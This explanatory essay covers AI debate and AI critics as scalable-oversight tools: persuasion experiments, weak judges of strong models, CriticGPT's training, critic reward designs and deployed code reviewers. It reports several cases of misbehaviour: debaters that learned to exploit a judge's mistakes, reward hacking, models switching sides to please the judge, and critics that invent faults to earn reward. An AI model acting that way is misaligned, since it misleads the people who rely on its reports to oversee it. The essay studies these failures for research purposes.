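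Organisations were assigning people to object long before language models existed. From 1587 the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, as the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church abolished the post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and so was arguing a view he already held, not one he had been assigned.

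The case for devil's advocates comes from experiments that compared them with no opposition. Charles Schwenk pooled such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on techniques that add conflict to group decisions, say that groups also make better judgements with a devil's advocate than with expert-based methods that involve no conflict.

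Nemeth's experiments instead compared a devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed. In one, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. All the participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters had scripted every message the participants read, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants who had faced a real dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position.

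Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) made the comparison stricter in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed comments from a script, then proposed solutions. The accomplice was either a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the majority, or one known to believe what the script said. Only the real dissenter led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to believe the script did no better than the other two.

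That advocate held the same opinion as the real dissenter, as everyone knew, and used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role. So the real dissenter's advantage can't have come from better arguments, or from evidence that someone had independently reached another view. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind.

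This is consistent with Schwenk, since a devil's advocate can be worse than a real dissenter and still better than no dissenter. Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and solutions but didn't measure whether people reached a right answer.

Later experiments suggest that the two kinds of dissent can work together. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed from the start searched for information less one-sidedly than groups with a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to keep putting money into a losing option.

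An AI system can also be the assigned opponent. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students revise a plan for a city website. Students who received objections from an AI agent reported reconsidering more than students who just reviewed their own work, but so did students who only read instructions on how to look for such objections. The task had no right answer, so the study does not show whether the objections helped students find the truth.

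### Arguing for an answer the model doesn't hold

If models argue better for their own views, a debate with assigned sides could still reveal which side the debaters believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions of opinion, many of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times, with rewordings, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer. The models then debated one another, taking both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

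All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without knowing which ones matched that model's view, it preferred the ones that argued against that view and rated them clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain why debaters win more often when defending their own view. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models defended it. Suppose a judge picks the side it favours 85% of the time and the debaters share its view on 80% of questions. A debater defending its own view then wins 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 71% of debates, without being any more persuasive. Having each model argue both sides doesn't remove this effect, because a model's own view is always on the same side of a given question.

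Even when models choose their own sides, they may not defend the views they hold. Carro and colleagues also told models that the judge was likely to disagree with them, and asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour.

### Models that drop their role

A model may also stop arguing for its assigned side. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured how often this happens in a system that rates political statements. One model reads each statement critically, and another reads it charitably, looking for a legitimate point behind it. Both see a fact-check. Across five attempts at each of 30 English statements, the critical model kept to its role in 80% of its texts and the charitable model in only 10%. Nearly half of the charitable model's texts were outright critical.

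Models seem to attack far more readily than they defend here, but most of that gap seems to come from the choice of model and prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the critical role and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the charitable one, and Claude's instructions gave the fact-check priority over its role. After Dietrich rewrote those instructions, Claude kept the charitable role in 39% of texts and Mistral Large kept it in 67%, though the second figure may be too high because Mistral Large classified all the texts, including its own. In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini kept it in about 52% of texts.

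Both roles tended to fail when they conflicted with the model's own assessment of the facts. Gemini was told to criticise the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, but defended it in two of five attempts. Dietrich says mainstream economics supports that statement. Across all the statements, Claude always kept the charitable role when it rated a statement as plausible and never when it rated one as factually distorted. But Claude produced the rating and the text in the same run, so this pattern can't show that the facts caused Claude to drop the role.

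A debater that gives up a case it can't support can be useful. If a model told to attack a corrected "/safedir" function reports that it can't find a flaw, the judge learns more than from a forced objection. The model's dissent then depends on what it believes, as sincere dissent does. But the report can mislead the judge if that belief is wrong. A model that wrongly thinks abspath() resolves symbolic links may also give up its attack on the faulty function.

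### What a debate has to beat

In the usual form of consultancy, the experimenter assigns the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. This can make debate look better than it is. Let c be the probability that the consultant defends the right answer, a the probability that the judge accepts right advice, and r the probability that the judge rejects wrong advice. With two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is

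c × a + (1 − c) × r.

Suppose the judge is trusting, with a at 0.9 and r at 0.3. If the experimenter assigns the consultant each side equally often, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the consultant instead defends the answer it believes, and that answer is correct 90% of the time, the judge is right 84% of the time. A debate that gave this judge 70% accuracy would therefore be 10 points better than the assigned consultant and 14 points worse than the consultant that chose its side.

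Elasky and colleagues therefore use *open consultancy*, which Fabien Roger described in 2024. In this setup, the consultant chooses the answer it defends. Assigned consultancy is still useful for testing how well a judge copes with an adviser that sets out to mislead. The appropriate comparison depends on whether a user is more worried about honest mistakes or deception.

### Judges who lack information and judges who lack ability

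Two experiments from 2024 are the usual starting point. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan and colleagues asked questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate still when the debaters were more persuasive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as maths, coding and logic, in which the judge was a weaker model but saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly, and could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

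A judge who lacks information needs different help from one who lacks ability. A programmer who hasn't seen the "/safedir" function lacks information, and a debater can supply it by quoting the line with startswith(). A manager who has the code but can't read Python lacks ability, so the quotation doesn't help, and the manager needs an argument that can be checked without that skill. Supervising models that are more capable than people mostly involves this second, harder problem, so success with hidden passages is weak evidence that debate would help with it.

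### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that were less capable than the models they judged. One copy of a stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy acted as critic and decided whether to agree. Each argued for its position, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 on right solutions and their F1 on wrong ones.

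The table compares debate with open consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
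| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped a lot in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking claims itself. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said.

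Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only five pairings. In each pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, a single independent critique. In the pairings that benefited, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Extra advocacy did not replace the critique, since adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the code tasks.

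In the pairings that benefited, the judge's final score was also within three points of the critic's. A user could have taken the critic's verdict without a judge and done about as well. A judge is supposed to protect the user when the critic is wrong or dishonest, but this experiment didn't include a dishonest critic.

### Debaters that may concede

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether opposition is needed. They had pairs of strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. In the debate version, each model defended its own first answer for five turns and couldn't concede, so the models held the views they defended, at least at the start. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement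 depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer.

The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. The last row shows the accuracy of always taking the first answer of the better model in each pair.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
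| Separate explanations from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Cooperation | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always the better model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did far better than the judge alone, but on every question one of the two debaters had the right answer. Choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, so the arguments gave the judges nothing useful beyond a shortlist of two answers. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge, model pair and dataset, debate also did worse than showing the judge both models' separate explanations.

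Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, mostly because the judge rarely had to choose between answers. The models agreed on about 98% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer almost every time. The accuracy figures imply that the two models settled on the wrong answer on roughly 35% of the questions, although one of them had started with the right one. Models conform in the same way in round tables, and a judge that accepts whatever they agree on can't correct the error.

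That also explains why the judge's strength matters. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, added GPT-4 as a judge, and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Cooperation scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the stronger ones. A better judge can make better use of a debate, but has little to add once the advisers agree. The differences are small, though, and come from one pair of advisers.

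Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they argue that dishonest models would undermine both debate and cooperation. But in the game that Irving and colleagues designed, a debater wins by exposing the other's lie, and cooperation removes that incentive. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues therefore favours cooperation between honest models, but it doesn't test dishonest models, which debate was designed to handle.

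### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

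Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the statement they were judging. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single consultant assigned to defend either the true or the false statement. This is the best evidence here that an opponent helps human judges, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so chance could have produced the nine-point gap in final accuracy. The debate group also started ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve.

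Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them discuss the debate. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, people's accuracy stayed at about 63% when they discussed the debate they had read.

The researchers also used models as judges. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for judges that were not instructed to hold any beliefs. The last column gives the break-even ratio described earlier. For debate to raise accuracy, the rate at which it corrects wrong judgements must be more than this many times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

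| Judge | Before | After | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 2.6 |

The ratios make the contrast in the paper's title less surprising. People started below 50%, so even a debate that left them guessing at random would have raised their accuracy. Most of the models were already accurate before the debate, so their accuracy had much further to fall. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and raised people's, but the model was still far more accurate afterward, so a user who only wanted the right answer would do better to ask it.

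But starting accuracy doesn't fully explain how much judges gain from debate. Gemma-3-4B ended up slightly below chance, so the debates misled it. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold true or false general beliefs, which lowered starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 and 10 percentage points, but barely changed that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to hold false beliefs, debate lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%. The judges were told to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Some of these results may therefore measure how closely a model sticks to a role rather than how well it weighs arguments.

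### Why the results differ

A judge's general ability is a poor guide to whether debate will help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles on its own but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming tasks and gained almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ, but it fits Elasky and colleagues' view that a judge mainly needs to be able and willing to test a specific claim.

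Debate produced the clearest gains for model judges on tasks where they could test a critic's objections. If a critic says that a rule fails on one of the example grids, the judge can apply the rule to that grid. A small model reading two conflicting accounts of a graduate-level chemistry problem may have no comparable check, and the people judging claims about supersonic aircraft had to rely on which story sounded more plausible.

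The freedom to agree probably matters too. Elasky and colleagues' critic could endorse a solution it thought was right, and Jiang and colleagues' cooperating models could change their minds. The judge could therefore benefit from what the stronger models believed, which a debater hides when it must defend a fixed answer. But the same freedom makes it easy for a dishonest model to mislead the judge. None of these experiments varied the freedom to choose a side while keeping the models, judges and questions the same.

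They also all used models that had not been trained to win debates, although debate was originally meant as a training method. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions two training experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. This raised accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* than ordinary training on a model's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

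Anyone who wants to use a judged debate can test the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. For functions like the one for "/safedir", they can collect some with known faults and some without, and check whether the critic tells them apart better than the judge does alone. They can then give the judge a few false objections, such as a claim that a symbolic link gets past a function that uses realpath(), and see whether the judge runs the code or accepts the objection without checking.

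## Do the faults critics find outweigh their false alarms?

Testing an objection takes a programmer time whether or not the objection is right. If most of a critic's objections are false, the programmer may do better to ignore the critic.

As with the verifier described earlier, the share of a critic's objections that are false depends partly on how common faults are. If 10 of 100 code changes contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 7 of those and 9 of the 90 clean ones, only 7 of its 16 warnings (44%) are correct. For 90% of its warnings to be correct while it still caught those 7 bugs, it would have to flag fewer than one of the 90 clean changes. If only 1% of changes had a serious bug, the same critic would produce 7 correct warnings and 99 false ones for every 1,000 changes.

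Asking a model to find faults can also lead it to make some up. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first gave a model the changed lines of code and told it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model returned many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

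### What a warning is worth

Trębacz and colleagues want a code reviewer to report a problem only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. They calculate the value of a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is the cost that a correct warning avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking a warning, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one.

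Take the critic whose warnings are right 7 times in 16, and measure costs in minutes of a programmer's time. The costs here are invented. A serious bug costs 300 minutes if it gets through, and checking a warning takes 20. A false alarm costs another 30, perhaps because the programmer "repairs" code that was fine. The value of a warning is then

0.4375 × 300 − 20 − 0.5625 × 30 ≈ 94 minutes.

Now suppose a critic suggests reorganising a function. The suggestion is right 90% of the time, but saves only 5 minutes when it is. It takes 10 minutes to assess, and a bad reorganisation again costs 30. Its value is

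0.9 × 5 − 10 − 0.1 × 30 = −8.5 minutes.

So a warning that is probably wrong can still be worth reading. Some criticisms can waste time even though they are almost certainly right. For example, Trębacz and colleagues note that a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook may not be worth pointing out.

The base rate of bugs matters here too. If only 1% of changes have a serious bug, about 6.6% of the first critic's warnings are right, and the average warning loses the programmer about 28 minutes. The programmer should then ignore the warnings or ask for fewer of them, even though the critic and the kind of bugs haven't changed.

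In practice nobody knows P(correct) exactly. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to grade its reviewer's comments, but they found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing comments on familiar code, then finding after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. A programmer who gave up after 20 minutes would count such a comment as a false alarm and leave the bug in place.

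### How OpenAI trained a critic in 2024

The critic that commented on the "/safedir" function was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. McAleese and colleagues trained it and ran it as follows:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
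2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code: three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on the bugs it caught, the problems it invented and its overall quality.
3. The researchers trained a *reward model* to predict the overall ratings.
4. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning. The critic wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring critiques more likely.
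5. When the trained critic reviewed an answer, a search program made it write 28 candidate critiques, repeatedly forcing it to quote another passage and comment on it. The program kept the candidate with the highest total of reward-model score and a bonus for each quoted passage.

The inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed less about which critique was better when the code had no known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

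A larger bonus in the last step favors longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments gets 1.0 from the reward model and one with four comments gets 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1, but with a bonus of 0.2, the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

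Only the raters' judgement kept the critic from earning rewards for false objections. Their instructions favoured accurate and concise critiques, but an objection too obscure for them to check could still score well. Most of the training code contained a bug, so the critic probably had little practice approving good code.

CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" function included the comment on startswith(), but it also objected that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages that might reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the last two issues.

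### What the critic found, and what it invented

On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more bugs than human reviewers did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

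CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs, so a fairer test used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and a person had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these errors to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT did.

The researchers also had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. These human-critic teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. They matched CriticGPT's comprehensiveness with fewer invented problems and nitpicks, so the contractors helped mostly by removing bad comments. But raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of contractors working alone only 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred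 CriticGPT's.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the person decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The critic evidently helped people notice faults, but about three quarters of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes caused by persuasive critiques.

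Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to how well contractors judged solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair, without running either one. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each working program, while the critic wrote only one critique per program. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in compute explains the result.

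### Rewarding critics for better answers

Human ratings are expensive, and raters can miss false objections. Later methods instead reward a critic according to how well a generator revises its answer using the critique. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the generator revises its answer five times using the same critique. A judge model compares each revision with the original, and the critic's reward is the share of comparisons the revision wins, with ties counting as half a win.

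A false objection therefore lowers the critic's reward if it makes the answer worse. But a critic that leaves a perfect answer alone can expect at best a tie, worth 0.5. It can earn 1 by suggesting a needless change if the judge happens to like the new wording, so it has little reason to say that an answer is fine.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied similar rewards on maths problems with known answers, where they could check whether each revision was right. They tried three rewards for the critic:

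| First answer | Revised answer | Reward for a right result | Reward for the change | Reward favouring corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three produced a good critic. Critics from the first two rarely led the generator to spoil a right answer, but they didn't help it fix many wrong ones. Critics from the third helped it fix more wrong answers but also led it to spoil more right ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

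A calculation shows why the third reward encourages false objections. Suppose an objection leads the generator to fix half of its wrong answers and spoil half of its right ones, while silence changes nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, then under the first reward objecting earns 0.5 on average and silence earns 1 − p, so the critic should object only if p is above 50%. The second reward gives the same threshold, because it only subtracts the first answer's score, which the critic can't affect. Under the third, objecting earns 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) and silence earns 0.2(1 − p), so the critic gains from objecting whenever p is above one sixth, even if the answer is probably right.

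Critique-RL therefore trains the two skills in stages. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer is right, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives 1 if the revised answer is right and another 0.2 if its verdict on the original was correct. A penalty also discourages it from moving far from the first-stage model. Wrongly rejecting a right answer now reduces the critic's reward by 0.2 even if the generator ignores the critique, and by 1.2 if the generator changes the answer to a wrong one.

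With this critic, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 75.7% to 87.7%, compared with 81.4% with the best critic trained only on results. The critic's verdicts were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the results-only critic. The gain was much smaller on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.8%. In tests with a smaller model, leaving out the first stage lowered scores by 1.0 point on harder maths problems and 2.8 points on AQuA, so training the critic's verdicts separately helped modestly.

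Xi and colleagues also compared the critic with a majority vote. One round with a critic takes three outputs (an answer, a critique and a revision), so they gave the vote three times as many answers, and the critic still did better. That supports using compute on a critic, although the comparison leaves out the resources used to train it. The critic had also received reinforcement learning that the generator hadn't.

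### Checking the objection itself

A critic can reject a wrong answer for a reason that it made up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training allowed this. The verifier described the faults in a proof and then scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close the score came to a human expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the fault it described didn't exist.

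They closed this gap with a *meta-verifier*, a second model trained to assess whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with an invented explanation can receive no reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better analyses.

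*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) also uses two checks to select critiques for training a stronger model. The revised answer must be correct, and the critique must be relevant and useful. The second check removes critiques that preceded a correction without contributing to it.

*RLAC* (2025) goes further by training the critic and the generator against each other, using an outside check to settle each dispute. In one experiment, the generator writes a short biography and the critic names one claim in it that it thinks is wrong. A program called FactScore checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong and appears in the biography, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0. For code, the critic proposes a test that the generator's program might fail.

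Training this way takes fewer checks because the checker examines only the facts that the critic picks out. For eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with about 439,000. The gains on code were smaller. One model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran far more tests.

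The gains depend on the outside check. When random results replaced the check's results, 60.7% of a smaller model's facts were correct after training, slightly less than the 61.9% before it. With a critic that was frozen so it no longer learned, the smaller model reached 82.5%, slightly more than the 81.7% it reached with a critic that kept learning. It did so partly by saying less, as its biographies contained about 18 correct facts instead of 22. On code, 42% of the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors at first, but only 34% did two rounds later, because the generator had learned to avoid the critic's usual objections.

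Even the critic that kept learning was often wrong. By the sixteenth round of training on biographies, about 60% of the facts it flagged as errors were correct. It had to flag one every time, even as the generator made fewer errors. False alarms do little harm in training, where a program checks each objection, but a person reading the same objections would find that most were false.

### Filtering objections before a person reads them

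A second model can also filter objections after training. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first lists possible errors in a mathematical proof, then checks whether each is real and serious. The first step covers the whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts, so it produces many objections, including false ones. The system rejects the proof if the second step confirms at least one objection.

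This works only if checking a named error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of research-level proofs, measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen bad item as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on named errors, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Their aim was to save experts' time without losing valid proofs, which can be very rare when models attempt open problems. They therefore limited the share of valid proofs that the system could reject to 5%, and then measured how many invalid ones it removed. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, the number an expert has to read for each valid proof found is

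1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR).

On the research-level proofs, a vote among 16 overall judgements rejected 35.9% of the invalid ones, and the two-step system rejected 58.0%. If 2% of proofs are valid and each method accepts 95% of the valid ones, an expert has to read about 34 proofs to find a valid one after the vote and about 23 after the two-step system, compared with 50 without any filter. The two-step system also did better when both methods used the same number of tokens. But Nie and colleagues chose each method's cut-off on the same proofs they used to test it, so the methods might reject more than 5% of valid proofs in a new batch.

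They also used the system, with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems in mathematics. Experts confirmed that it found real mistakes in all 11, though the main results survived after corrections. This is strong evidence that critics can find faults in difficult work, but it doesn't measure how many false objections the system also raised.

### Why deployed reviewers favour precision

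OpenAI's code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs, which CriticGPT couldn't do. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it was given only the changed lines. Training it specifically for review improved it further. In their budget experiment, extra computation mainly reduced false alarms.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. The 46% and 53% figures are only a rough guide to precision, because an author can act on a false alarm, especially if an AI agent makes the edit, or decide that a real fault isn't worth fixing.

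Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs so that it raises fewer false alarms. They reason that programmers stop using tools that are slow or noisy, and that a reviewer can't prevent bugs if nobody reads its comments. A team can change this balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, everything it finds, or something in between.

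They make the opposite choice for the automated checks they use to train code-writing models. No person reads each objection, so C_verification is close to zero, and a single false alarm does little damage. They can therefore design the checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what a programmer intended.

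Using one model both to train a code generator and to review code for programmers could make it less useful for each job. A generator trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. A programmer shown every objection that was useful in training would soon stop reading them.

### Cloudflare's system

After its noisy first attempt, Cloudflare divided the work among as many as seven specialised reviewers, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. Their prompts list what to ignore as well as what to report. For example, the security reviewer's prompt excludes theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare's engineers found these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts.

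A coordinating model then reads all the reports, merges duplicates, and drops speculation, nitpicks and false positives. It can check uncertain reports against the source code. It leans towards approving changes, so a single warning in otherwise clean code doesn't block a change, but a critical problem does. An engineer can override the system by writing "break glass" in a comment.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took under four minutes, and the average cost was $1.19. The reviews contained 159,103 findings, about 1.2 each. In Cloudflare's breakdown by specialist, about 5% of findings were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions. Under the formula for the value of a finding, suggestions are the most likely to take more time than they save.

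Cloudflare reports how many findings its reviewers made but not how many were correct. Engineers overrode the system on only 0.6% of changes, but that rate doesn't measure how often its findings were false, because engineers can ignore a mistaken suggestion and the system rarely blocks a change. They may also use the override to ship an urgent fix before the review has begun.

### What programmers do with the comments

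In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, outside researchers (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this using 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 open-source Python projects. 72.9% of Copilot's comments were marked as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These figures don't rank the reviewers' accuracy, because the reviewers made different kinds of comment. Most of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, while many of Copilot's concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

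A project member can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, and an unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Programmers had accepted the comment in 114 of them, said the code was intentional in 112, and called the suggestion incorrect in 67.

But programmers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. The other 93% could be false alarms, trivial points or real bugs that nobody looked into. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to lead to action, and long or complex ones were less likely to do so. A reviewer can therefore raise its resolution rate by making comments easier to act on, without making them more accurate.

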